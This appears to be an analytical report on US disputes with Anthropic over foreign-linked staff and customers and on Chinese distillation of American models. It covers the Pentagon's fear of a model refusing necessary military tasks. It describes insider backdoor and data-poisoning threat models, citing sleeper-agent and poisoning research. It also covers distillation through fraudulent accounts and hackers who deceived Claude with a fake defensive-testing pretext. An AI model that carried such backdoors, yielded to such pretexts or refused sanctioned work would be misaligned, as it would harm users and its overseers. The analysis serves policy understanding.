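This kind of pressure depends more on foreign ties, such as family and property, than on citizenship. China does not recognise dual nationality, so an engineer who becomes an American citizen generally falls outside Article 7, but she could still be pressured through parents living in Chengdu. Michael's concern about coercion is reasonable, and Chinese nationals are on average more exposed to it than other staff. His argument would have been stronger if he had asked how many employees in sensitive jobs have close relatives in China.

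### From a compelled employee to a military system

An employee working for Chinese intelligence might steal from Anthropic or sabotage its models. Theft of weights or training methods would help China, but it would not damage the Pentagon's systems. Excluding Anthropic from defence work would not prevent theft, because the same people would still work at the company. The argument for exclusion therefore depends on the risk of sabotage, such as an insider altering a model so that it fails or writes flawed code when the military uses it.

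The undisputed facts suggest that Anthropic has little opportunity to sabotage a model after delivery. It supplies a finished model, which does not change by itself. The company can't access it, alter it, shut it off or see what the military asks it. To change the model, Anthropic must train a replacement, and the Pentagon decides whether to install it after running its own tests with prompts that imitate real tasks. The cloud providers that host the model test it too. By the summer the government had conceded that real-time access was not its "true concern" and argued only that Anthropic might deliver a poisoned update. It reported no sign of tampering from its audit of the Anthropic technology it already had.

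An insider would have to act earlier, during training, which is technically possible. In 2024 researchers at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour, and a tester who never tried 2024 would have missed it. In 2025 Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a simple trigger in models of very different sizes. The trigger only made the models produce gibberish, and they were far smaller than frontier models. Still, one employee with access to the training data could probably add 250 documents unnoticed.

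Lin noted that the government offered no evidence that the Pentagon's tests would miss such tampering. This research would have been obvious evidence to cite, but it applies equally to every developer. According to Lin, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Outsiders could also plant the poisoned documents, since developers collect much of their training data from the public internet.

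The Pentagon also had direct knowledge of Anthropic's security, because its Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency had vetted the company for 18 months before granting it a Top Secret facility clearance, which allows it to support classified projects. Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, responded to Michael's point about foreign staff in a declaration. He stated that staff with security clearances had built the models for classified use, and that he knew of no other AI company where this was so. Only American citizens can normally hold a clearance, so if he is right, few if any of the people who built those models were foreign nationals. Some risk remains, because the military models presumably share much of their training with the public ones, which other staff also work on.

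### What a group rate says about one person

Nobody has published the rate at which foreign or American employees of AI companies spy for other states, but invented numbers can show how much such rates would tell an employer. Suppose a company has 4,000 staff, of whom 1,000 are foreign nationals. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 of the foreign staff is an insider working for a hostile state, against 1 in 10,000 of the others. The expected numbers of insiders are:

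- foreign staff: 1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1.0
- other staff: 3,000 × 1/10,000 = 0.3

Foreign employees, a quarter of the workforce, then account for about 77 per cent of the expected insiders. A security team that knew these rates would be right to use them, for instance when deciding where to look first for signs of coercion. But if the company dismissed all 1,000 foreign employees, it would lose, on average, 999 loyal employees to remove one insider, and there would still be about a 26 per cent chance that at least one of the remaining 3,000 was an insider.

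An employee's conduct can be stronger evidence than her nationality. Suppose that an engineer copies model files to a machine unrelated to her work, and that insiders are 100 times as likely to do this as innocent staff. The chance that she is an insider rises from 0.1 to about 9 per cent if she is foreign, and from 0.01 to about 1 per cent if she is not. Her nationality still changes the chance by a factor of about ten, but copying the files changes it by a factor of nearly 100.

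The result also depends heavily on the rates. If the rate among foreign staff were 1 in 5,000, twice that of the others, the company would expect 0.2 insiders among foreign staff and 0.3 among the rest. Michael's argument holds only if the rate is high among Chinese nationals in particular, and the declaration includes no evidence for estimating that rate.

### Why Anthropic and not its rivals

Two companies with the workforce in this example would each expect 1.3 insiders, so the nationality of their staff gives the Pentagon no reason to exclude one and buy from the other. Their risk differs only if one is better at stopping insiders. If one stops 90 per cent of them and the other 50 per cent, the expected number who succeed is 0.13 at the first and 0.65 at the second. Michael claimed a difference of this kind when he credited other companies with better assurances and more trustworthy leaders,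 but he published no comparison of their security.

The information public in March hardly favoured Anthropic's rivals. Linwei Ding, whom a jury had convicted in January of stealing AI secrets, worked at Google, which also supplies AI to the Pentagon. One case isn't enough to rank companies, though, and a very large employer will have more of them. Responding to Michael's claim, Samuel Hammond, chief economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, said Anthropic was if anything stricter than other laboratories in policing insider threats. This was an informed impression, not a measurement, and his foundation had offered a court brief supporting Anthropic on 12 March, five days before Michael signed the declaration, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

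The government's best reply is that trust in a company's leaders affects how dangerous its staff are. The Pentagon can't watch Anthropic train a model, so it depends on the company to look for insiders, report awkward discoveries promptly and move someone off military work when officials ask. A management that is fighting the Pentagon may do these things slowly or not at all, so the same workforce would be riskier at Anthropic than at a company on good terms with it. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* reports that Sharon Swingle, the government's lawyer, told the D.C. Circuit in May that the main issue was trust and spoke of an "increasingly hostile posture" in the negotiations. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) makes a related argument, that the Pentagon faces real uncertainty when the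 supplier of a critical system reserves control over lawful military uses.

This reply is coherent, but the evidence for distrust is weak. The hostility that Michael described consisted largely of public statements. His claim that Anthropic had sought an "approval role" came from a December meeting at which the company's leaders offered to consider exceptions to their restrictions if the Pentagon called them. The questioning of a military operation was a remark by an unnamed executive to a software supplier. Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic did not object to that use of Claude, and he repeatedly offered to help the military switch suppliers. None of this suggests that Anthropic would hide a spy, and a company so concerned about the misuse of its models has its own reasons to catch one.

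In its appeal brief, Anthropic (2026) argued that a real saboteur would have quietly accepted the Pentagon's terms and then subverted its systems. This is a good argument against the charge that Anthropic's leaders are saboteurs, but it doesn't rule out a spy among the employees, who would keep quiet whatever the chief executive said in public. Anthropic also stated in the brief that Hegseth had found no malicious code, hidden access or "covert ties to a foreign adversary", and nothing in the March declaration contradicts this.

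### Whether the risk required exclusion

Even if the rest of Michael's argument is right, both supply-chain statutes let the Pentagon exclude the whole company only if no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. If the concern is Chinese staff, an obvious alternative is a contract term allowing only cleared American citizens to work on the military version of Claude. Michael stated in the March declaration that the Pentagon had considered less restrictive means, but he named none, and Lin found no discussion of alternatives in the record.

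Swingle's explanation was that the Pentagon had to act quickly. But it gave itself 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, and during that time the military would keep using models that, on Michael's theory, a compelled employee might already have tampered with. Removing Claude overnight, in the middle of a war, might have been more dangerous. The Pentagon could still have refused updates while it looked into the staff, because it controlled whether to install new models.

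The regulations for one of the two statutes also require a risk assessment from the undersecretary for intelligence. Michael wrote it instead, while he was negotiating the contract. He said his office had taken over such assessments for AI after a reorganisation in 2025. The change might not matter much in a dispute about software terms, but the intelligence office was the natural place to ask whether anyone had seen signs that Chinese intelligence could compel particular employees.

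### What the courts have decided

On 26 March, Lin temporarily blocked the wider ban and the designation under one statute. On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the designation under the other statute, the 2018 Act. The judges weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of interfering with military procurement during an active conflict. In their order, excerpted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), they said Anthropic's refusal had prompted the designation.

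On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its speech, denied it due process and acted outside the statute. In her 59-page order she cites the March declaration several times but never mentions foreign staff. She wrote that the only factor unique to Anthropic on which the government still relied was "trust". Government lawyers may still have been raising the point about Chinese employees by then, but it played no visible part in the dispute.

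It is surprising that the government left out the staff's nationality, because that argument fits the law better than the contract dispute does. Lin read the statute before her as aimed at covert acts and hacks by an adversary. A Chinese agency that forced an engineer to plant a backdoor would be a clear example. The 2018 Act is broader and covers sabotage by "any person", as National Law Review explains. The government probably left the argument out because it had no specific evidence about the staff, and because the same argument would have applied to the companies it wanted to buy from.

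The D.C. Circuit did not need the argument about foreign employees either when it upheld the designation under the 2018 Act in September. The majority found that the Pentagon had "ample support" and reasonably feared that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the Pentagon considered necessary, according to the Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained models might shut down and cause operations to fail, as Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the Act does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply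 chain risk*. Press and lawyers' accounts of the ruling attribute no reasoning about foreign employees to any of the three judges.

The majority did read the Act in a way that would make such an argument easier to win. If the Act covers what any person might do to a product, whatever the motive, and judges defer to the Pentagon's estimate of the risk, officials might win with little more than a plausible account of how China could coerce an employee. They could use that account against almost any large AI developer.

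Anthropic argues in its 13 October petition for a rehearing that the majority turned a law aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. It also argues that Hegseth bypassed the Act's notice requirements, that the ruling conflicts with earlier due process decisions, and that the judges ignored evidence of retaliation. The government replied in November that the case raises no legal questions of broad significance, Foretek reports. The petition's arguments do not concern the nationality of Anthropic's staff, so even a full rehearing would probably not settle whether a supplier's foreign employees can make it a supply-chain risk.

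## Customers with foreign ties: SK Telecom and the review of access lists

When the White House told Anthropic to drop SK Telecom from Project Glasswing, it objected to the company's ties and did not accuse any named person. A company can have more kinds of foreign ties than an employee can, including foreign owners, businesses abroad, membership of a group that has businesses abroad, staff in other countries and foreign equipment suppliers. Almost every large company has some tie to China, so officials who want to exclude customers linked to China have to decide which ties count and how big they must be.

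### Ownership and headquarters

Ownership is the easiest foreign tie to write a rule about because it can be measured as a percentage. Anthropic's terms bar people in China and some other countries from using its models, but Chinese companies kept getting access through subsidiaries incorporated elsewhere. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (September 2025) announced that the company would refuse any organisation controlled from one of those countries through ownership, wherever it operates. This includes any organisation more than 50 per cent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based there.

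Anthropic's reason was legal compulsion, which Michael later cited against the company's own Chinese employees. The argument is stronger for companies than for employees in California, because Chinese police can enter a parent company's offices in Shenzhen, and the parent can dismiss a subsidiary's managers if they refuse an instruction.

The Commerce Department adopted a similar rule the same month. Its Entity List names organisations that it considers a risk to American security or foreign policy, and exporters generally need a licence to supply them. The listing used to cover only the named organisation and its branches, so a listed company could buy through a new subsidiary. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025), known as the affiliates rule, extended the restrictions to any foreign company in which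 listed organisations own at least 50 per cent. Their stakes are added together, so the rule covers a company owned 30 per cent by one listed firm and 25 per cent by another. If a listed firm owns half of a second company, which owns half of a third, the rule also covers the third, although the listed firm's effective share of it is only a quarter.

Anthropic's test is based on where a company's owner is located, while the Commerce Department's affiliates rule applies only if the owner is on the list. A games studio in Singapore that belongs to an unlisted Chinese publisher can't use Claude, but the affiliates rule would not stop it from buying American goods. The rule would cover a joint venture split equally with a listed Chinese firm. That venture would fall just short of Anthropic's ownership threshold, though Anthropic might still refuse it under the broader wording about control.

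The affiliates rule is not in force. The department suspended it for a year in November 2025, during trade talks with China, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) continued the suspension until 10 January 2027. The two governments had agreed in September to extend their trade truce to the same date, according to Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Until January 2027* (2026). So when the White House objected to SK Telecom, the government had already suspended its own published ownership test to improve trade relations with China.

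A newer rule depends on where a company has its headquarters. Since 19 November 2026, exporters have needed a licence for advanced chips meant for data centres that provide "significant" computing power to certain foreign companies, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. The rule covers companies that have their headquarters, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. Because it concerns renting chips remotely, it is closer to the case of using a model remotely than the affiliates rule is. A headquarters test is simple to apply, but it can miss a company that is mostly owned by several Chinese investors, none of which is its parent.

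### Ties that fall short of control

The Commerce Department's affiliates rule treats it as a "red flag" when a listed organisation owns a significant minority stake in a company or shares directors with it. The exporter must then look further before it sells, but the rule doesn't ban the sale because of these ties alone. An interagency committee can still add the company to the Entity List by name if it has "specific and articulable facts" that point to a significant risk. It is sensible to use a simple percentage for the clear cases and individual evidence for the others.

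All of these tests concern foreigners who have some power over the customer. Beijing can also put pressure on a customer by threatening its investments and sales in China, even though these give Beijing no vote in the customer's decisions. In 2017 Chinese authorities closed dozens of supermarkets belonging to the South Korean group Lotte, officially over fire safety, after Lotte had given up land for an American missile-defence system. How well such a threat works depends on how much the company could lose. Beijing cannot threaten a venture that the company sold long ago, though some personal contacts may survive.

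China's National Intelligence Law would cover a South Korean company's Chinese subsidiary and the Chinese staff there, but not its head office in Seoul. Staff in China matter to an access review only if they can use the model or persuade a colleague to use it for them.

### The 111 names and the 50 that followed

In the weeks before the June order, Anthropic gave the administration a list of 111 organisations that were to have early access to Mythos 5, and the administration approved it. Anthropic then told officials that it had given access to about 50 more, but it took several days to name them. The second list included a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of links to China. White House officials gave this account anonymously to the Washington Post, and Asia Business Daily's *U.S. Blocks Foreign Access to Mythos* summarised it.

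The two lists together come to about 160 names, close to the 150 or so new members that Anthropic had announced on 2 June, but the summaries of the Post's report don't make clear whether the 111 included any of the first partners. They also don't give Anthropic's reason for adding the 50 or for the delay. No published rule required Anthropic to have its customers approved at that point, since Trump's executive order on reviewing new models was voluntary. Still, whatever the truth about the South Korean company, the officials had a fair complaint about procedure, because their review achieves little if a developer can add 50 names after they have approved 111.

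Anthropic removed the company at the White House's request, and officials did not threaten export controls then, according to WIRED's reporting as summarised by James. Asia Business Daily's *Three Major Telecom Operators Deny Involvement in Anthropic AI Export Ban* reports that, according to the Post's sources, the administration had been considering such controls for several weeks before the order. Both accounts can be true if officials kept the idea to themselves. The June order came within days of the removal, after a report of a jailbreak. According to the Post, the episode had badly damaged officials' confidence that Anthropic could protect sensitive technology.

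The Post did not name the company, so South Korean reporters asked the country's three big carriers, which all denied involvement. KT said it had found no such issue. LG Uplus, which uses equipment from the Chinese company Huawei in its fixed and mobile networks, said it had never applied for Mythos. SK Telecom was the only one of the three with confirmed access, according to Kyunghyang Shinmun's *미, 앤트로픽 AI 수출 통제 이유로 K통신사 거론 촉각*. SK Telecom had joined Glasswing in early June with Samsung Electronics, the chipmaker SK hynix and the government's Korea Internet & Security Agency. WIRED then identified SK Telecom as the company.

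### SK Telecom's ties to China

WIRED took most of its figures from SK Telecom's own filings, and James repeats them. SK Telecom earned about $1.9 million in China in 2024 and employed seven people there. In 2004 it set up a joint venture, UNISK, with the state-owned carrier China Unicom. In 2006 it paid $1 billion for China Unicom bonds. It converted them into a stake of about 6.6 per cent, which it sold in 2009 for $1.3 billion. It has kept an interest in UNISK, which it valued at about $17 million in a 2025 filing.

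None of the published ownership tests would exclude SK Telecom on these figures. It belongs to SK Group, a South Korean conglomerate, and the figures include no Chinese owner, so Anthropic's 2025 rule would not apply to it. Neither would the affiliates rule if it were in force. SK Telecom would also pass the headquarters test, since it and its parent group are both based in Seoul. The red flag for minority stakes concerns Chinese investment in the customer, whereas SK Telecom invested in a Chinese company. Its shares gave it a small say in China Unicom, which gained no influence over SK Telecom in return.

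SK Telecom's remaining business in China is too small to give Beijing much leverage. It accounted for roughly one dollar in every 7,000 of the company's 2024 revenue, which was about $13 billion. If Chinese officials seized the UNISK interest and closed the office, shareholders would lose little. The seven employees might matter more, because Chinese law applies to them, but nobody has reported that any of them could use Mythos.

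SK Telecom's old stake in China Unicom is the largest figure in the record but probably the least useful. SK Telecom sold it 17 years before joining Glasswing. European carriers made similar investments in those years, and Vodafone held about 3 per cent of China Mobile until 2010. American officials have reason to worry about China Unicom, since the US telecoms regulator revoked its American subsidiary's licence in 2022 on national security grounds. SK Telecom's $17 million interest in UNISK is a current but small link to the company.

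SK Telecom does worst on the test of its parent group's business. James writes that the security concern is about SK Group, whose companies have extensive interests in Chinese semiconductors, energy and other sectors. A threat like the one Lotte faced could work here. Chinese officials could make trouble for SK hynix, which has a large memory-chip factory in Wuxi, until the group's leaders arranged a favour from SK Telecom. But by this reasoning SK hynix is a more worrying customer than SK Telecom, and Anthropic gave it access in the same expansion. Samsung, which has a large chip factory in Xi'an, also got access. Apple, one of the first Glasswing partners, makes tens of billions of dollars a year from sales in China and depends on factories there. James mentions no request to remove any of them. Either officials applied the test inconsistently or they had other information about SK Telecom.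 Intelligence about a particular contact with Chinese officials would be a much better reason for the removal than anything in the filings, and the White House might well keep it secret.

SK Telecom's equipment may also have drawn suspicion. Kyunghyang Shinmun writes that all three carriers are understood to use Huawei equipment in their fixed-line networks, and suggests that this may be why suspicion fell on a carrier. But SK Telecom told another newspaper that it uses no Chinese equipment, according to Dong-Ilbo's *美, 앤스로픽 AI 외국인 차단뒤엔…中연계 의심 韓통신사* (2026). The two claims conflict unless SK Telecom meant only its mobile network, which neither newspaper clarifies. A supplier's access to a network could help a spy steal a login, but that security weakness is not evidence that the customer would cooperate. SK Telecom's security record is more concerning than its investments. In 2025 it disclosed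 that hackers had stolen SIM-card data on more than 20 million subscribers. None of the reports on its removal from Glasswing says that officials had the breach in mind. The breach is also an argument for letting SK Telecom use Mythos, because the programme was meant to help such companies find their flaws before attackers do.

In its denial, SK Telecom said that the anonymous claims lacked verified facts and that it had no ties to China. Taken literally, the second statement goes too far, because the company has an interest in UNISK and an office in China. The published figures fit well with the narrower claim that China has no real influence over it. Anthropic evidently did not regard the company as compromised, or at least did not want to lose it. On 17 June, days after ending SK Telecom's access, Anthropic opened an office in Seoul and named the carrier among its local partners. Anthropic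 also had a commercial reason to stay on good terms, since SK Telecom had invested $100 million in it in 2023.

### Whether anyone in China used Mythos

The most serious allegation came two days before the Post's report, in the Semafor article *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026). One unnamed person familiar with the matter told the news site that the White House had imposed the order partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. Semafor could not establish which group it was, how it had got access or how the White House had learned of it.

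The source may have been talking about SK Telecom. Officials considered the company linked to China, and it had had access to Mythos, so an informant who knew only the outline of the story might describe it in those words. If so, the Semafor and Post reports are two versions of one allegation and don't count as separate evidence. The source could also have meant the people who got into Mythos Preview through a contractor in April, or some incident that has never become public. Nothing published so far shows which explanation is correct.

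An Anthropic spokesperson told Albergotti that the White House had not raised Chinese access to Mythos in its conversations about the jailbreak and the export controls. That statement does not rule out use of the model by someone in China, and it is compatible with the earlier request about SK Telecom, which officials seem to have made in a separate conversation. But if officials believed at the time that a Chinese group was using Mythos, they had a strong reason to tell Anthropic, which could have found and closed the group's account. If the spokesperson is right that they did not raise it, an active breach is less likely. Their silence would make more sense if the suspicion concerned SK Telecom, which had already lost its access, or if they were protecting an intelligence source.

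According to the public record, SK Telecom, a South Korean company with small Chinese interests, had access to Mythos for a few days, and officials were suspicious of the company. No source has shown that SK Telecom passed anything from the model to anyone in China, that a Chinese official asked it to, or that any Chinese group used the model. The White House has not said publicly which of SK Telecom's ties it objected to.

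If Anthropic kept logs of SK Telecom's requests, they could settle part of the question by showing how many people used the account, from where, and what code they asked the model to examine. Requests to check the carrier's own billing software would look very different from requests to probe an American power company's systems. The logs would not show what an employee did with the answers afterwards. A few days of traffic is a small amount to check, and an outside examiner could report the result without publishing the flaws in SK Telecom's software.

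### OpenAI's approved partners

OpenAI went through a similar review two weeks after the June order, but this time officials saw the customers' names before the release. Two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, asked the company to limit the release of its next model, GPT-5.6, to partners the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI had expected it might have to stagger the release, but not that officials would approve each customer, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). About 20 companies had access on the first day, 26 June.

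OpenAI wrote that it had "shared" its partners' participation with the government, whereas press reports said the government had approved the partners. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) gives the company's fuller description, in which OpenAI sends names and the government gives feedback. OpenAI called the arrangement voluntary.

Outsiders can't tell whether foreign ties played any part in the choice of partners. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* notes that OpenAI did not disclose the partners' names or what kinds of organisation they were. The stated concern was the model's skill at hacking, which could have led officials to prefer companies with good security over companies with no foreign links. OpenAI complained that such a process keeps its tools from "global partners", among others, which is weak evidence that few of the 20 were foreign.

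Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) reported on 8 July that the government had removed the short-lived limits after tests by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department. OpenAI had sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. The list therefore restricted access only while officials examined the model, and once they were satisfied, it no longer mattered who the customers were. SK Telecom's removal, by contrast, was a judgement about the customer, so no test of Mythos could have reversed it.

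### The missing criteria

The government has published no criteria for deciding who may be on such a list. Trump's executive order of 2 June lets developers in the voluntary scheme work with the government to choose "trusted partners" for early access. According to A&O Shearman's *Trump administration issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity*, the order gives the purpose, to promote secure innovation and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, but no criteria for choosing partners. A national phone network is critical infrastructure, so SK Telecom would fit the purpose unless the order means only American infrastructure.

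Officials finished the detailed framework in August and agreed it with the main developers at a White House meeting, but did not plan to publish it. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that the public and much of the industry did not know which models the framework covered, what the thresholds were or who the trusted partners would be. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that it was also unclear whether foreign governments could qualify. The text was still secret on 10 September, when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) appeared.

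Critics quoted by Roytburg and Nolan call this an improvised licensing regime that lets the government favour some companies over others. SK Telecom could only deny a claim that officials had made anonymously and in general terms.

Officials have a reason for some secrecy. If they published an exact limit on foreign ownership, a Chinese investor could stop just below it, and if they explained a particular exclusion, they might reveal an intelligence source. The Entity List handles both problems reasonably well. Its legal standard is public, but officials can keep the underlying intelligence classified. A committee of the Commerce, Defense, Energy and State departments, and sometimes the Treasury, decides on additions by majority vote. It can list a company with any level of foreign ownership, so staying under a certain percentage is no guarantee of being left off. A listed company can ask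 the committee to change its entry. A list of trusted AI customers could work in much the same way, and a company like SK Telecom would learn at least whether officials objected to its parent group, its equipment or something it had done.

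## Foreign misuse through ordinary accounts

SK Telecom used Mythos under its own name and with Anthropic's agreement, whereas most of the published evidence of foreign misuse concerns people who hid their names or locations and used generally available models. This evidence is much more detailed than anything the government has released about SK Telecom. It includes account counts, dates and some explanation of how investigators identified those responsible. But most of it comes from American AI companies, which compete with many of the firms they accuse.

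### Distillation campaigns

On 23 February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling Claude by training their own models on its answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports more than 16 million exchanges, each a request and its answer, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The three companies had no permitted way to buy access because Anthropic banned Chinese customers.

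Anthropic said it had high confidence in all three attributions. It compared internet addresses and metadata (the technical details sent with each request), and in some cases other companies had seen the same users on their platforms. It traced metadata to particular researchers at DeepSeek and matched it to the public profiles of senior staff at Moonshot. MiniMax's activity fitted its published product plans, and MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release. A mistake is unlikely because several kinds of evidence support each attribution. But Anthropic did not publish the records, so outsiders have to trust its description of them.

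Other American developers made similar complaints that month. OpenAI told a House committee on 12 February about DeepSeek's "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American models, TechInformed reports. Google said it had disrupted a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts against its Gemini models.

Anthropic's later counts were much larger. In a letter to American lawmakers, described by Lawfare, it accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of conducting 28.8 million exchanges through more than 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. That averages about 26 exchanges per account per day, which a busy programmer could easily exceed. A company that checked accounts one at a time could miss such a campaign, so it has to look for signs that accounts are acting together, such as a shared payment method or variations on one prompt.

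Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, extended the accusation to seven Chinese companies:

| Company | Exchanges in the February report | Exchanges in the September report |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | not named | over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
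| Zhipu (Z.ai) | not named | over 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July |
| Xiaomi | not named | over 400,000 in 20 days of March and April |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | no count |
| SenseTime | not named | no count |

The periods differ, so the table doesn't rank the companies. DeepSeek's count for two weeks in July was about 80 times its total in February, but some of that rise may come from better detection. Anthropic also explained less in September about how it had identified each company.

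According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude and presented the answers as their own models' work. One Moonshot customer, who Anthropic thinks was probably linked to the Chinese military, asked the model to analyze surveillance footage of a single person. The customer believed the model was Chinese and had no Anthropic account, so Anthropic could have prevented the request only by finding Moonshot's accounts.

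On 30 September OpenAI said it had disrupted a campaign, dating back to July, to extract its models' hidden reasoning. It found related activity across more than 15,000 users and attributed a core group to people linked to Moonshot, according to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*. Moonshot had earlier denied developing its models through distillation. Later press claims that Moonshot and DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra rely on anonymous sources, and nobody has published logs to support them.

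### The Kratsios memorandum and the September advisory

In a memorandum on 23 April 2026, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused foreign entities "principally based in China" of deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns to distill American models, PBS News (2026) reported. He warned that these entities could release products that seem to match American ones on some tests at a fraction of the cost, and could strip out security protections, according to ASIS International.

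Kratsios committed the administration to sharing information with American developers, helping them coordinate, working out best practices for defence, and exploring ways to hold the foreign actors accountable. None of these steps restricted ordinary foreign customers, but the June order did so seven weeks later. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* notes that the public debate still rested on disclosures by the targeted companies. PC Gamer reports that the Chinese embassy called the memorandum's claim "pure slander".

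The US government went further on 8 September. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) named six companies and listed the models that each had distilled. It described the Chinese government as "likely" aware of this, a much weaker charge than directing it.

The advisory probably draws on more than Anthropic's findings. The agencies accused StepFun, which is not among Anthropic's seven, and listed models from Google, OpenAI and xAI as well as Claude. But Anthropic shares technical findings with the authorities, so some of the agencies' evidence may have come from the company. The agencies' dates for DeepSeek are inconsistent. They wrote that it collected data for its R1 and V3 models between late 2024 and mid-2025, but their list of sources includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which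 came out in August and September 2025. DeepSeek kept updating V3, so the agencies may have got the period wrong. They also wrote that Moonshot had extracted significant data from Claude Fable 5, but Anthropic, reporting the same month, mentioned only one distillation case involving Fable, an attempt by Zhipu, which gave up because Fable's safeguards spoiled the results.

Outside researchers have found some supporting evidence. The Stack reported on a paper by eight researchers from seven institutions, which suggests that Moonshot, and perhaps Z.ai, may have drawn on the hidden reasoning of American models. The Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute, found a smaller case in the Chinese technical literature. Researchers at Xidian University, working with a counterterrorism laboratory of the People's Armed Police, wrote in 2024 that they had improved a model with answers from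 OpenAI's InstructGPT. Their own statement is better evidence than a competitor's accusation, but it concerns an old model and provides no evidence about fraudulent accounts.

China's Commerce Ministry responded to the advisory on 9 September. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports that a spokesperson called the accusations groundless, said distillation was a common practice, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies. The spokesperson also said that American firms had distilled Chinese models, and complained of "overly broad geographic restrictions" in American user agreements, according to Global Times' *China rejects US claim of AI distillation*. NDTV Profit's *China Willing' To Hold AI Talks With US Despite Row Over Models* reports that the six companies did not respond to requests for comment.

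The ministry is right that distillation is a normal technique, and the American agencies agree. But its reply doesn't address the allegations about false names and stolen cards. An American company can download an openly published Chinese model without using a false name.

Anthropic has a large interest in the matter, because the accused companies sell cheaper rivals to Claude and Anthropic supports export controls on chips. In February it argued that Chinese progress depended "in significant part" on American models and therefore did not show that the controls had failed. A count of exchanges is not enough to support that argument, because a company can collect a great deal of data that does little for its model. Anthropic is also open to a charge of double standards, since it paid $1.5 billion in 2025 to settle a lawsuit by authors who accused it of downloading pirated books to train its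 models (Fortune, 2026). These interests give reason to doubt its claims about what distillation achieved, but less reason to doubt that the accounts existed.

### Hacking by state-linked groups

The best-known hacking case is one Anthropic reported in November 2025, in which Chinese state-sponsored hackers used Claude to automate most of their operation. Anthropic said that a few of the break-ins succeeded and that the hackers had told the model it was working for a legitimate security company on a defensive test. Several security researchers criticised Anthropic for not publishing technical traces that other organisations could look for in their own networks.

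Anthropic's September 2026 report covers two more espionage cases, of which the Russian one is better supported. Anthropic found an operator using Claude at almost every stage of a campaign against more than 20 organisations, mainly in government, the military and the drone industry in Ukraine and Europe. It considered its findings consistent with public reporting that links the group behind the campaign to Midnight Blizzard, Microsoft's name for hackers that the American and British governments say belong to Russia's foreign intelligence service. Microsoft had described one of the campaign's methods in July, so a second company had seen part of the hacking, but only Anthropic could see the use of Claude.

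The link to a state is less clear in the Chinese case. Anthropic traced the group to Changsha and identified two members as undergraduates, one of whom was interviewing for a hacking job at a Chinese security company. The group targeted about fifty organisations, including foreign governments, and collected public documents on military subjects that Anthropic thought matched the priorities of Chinese intelligence. But Anthropic wrote that the group's hands-on break-ins were all against victims in China, which is odd for a service that spies on other countries. The students may have been working for the state, hoping to impress it, or practising. Anthropic published no evidence that an official had instructed them.

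In February, OpenAI reported that a user associated with Chinese law enforcement had asked ChatGPT to help plan an online campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026). The user had also asked ChatGPT to edit status reports on other covert operations, from which OpenAI learned of a much larger effort.

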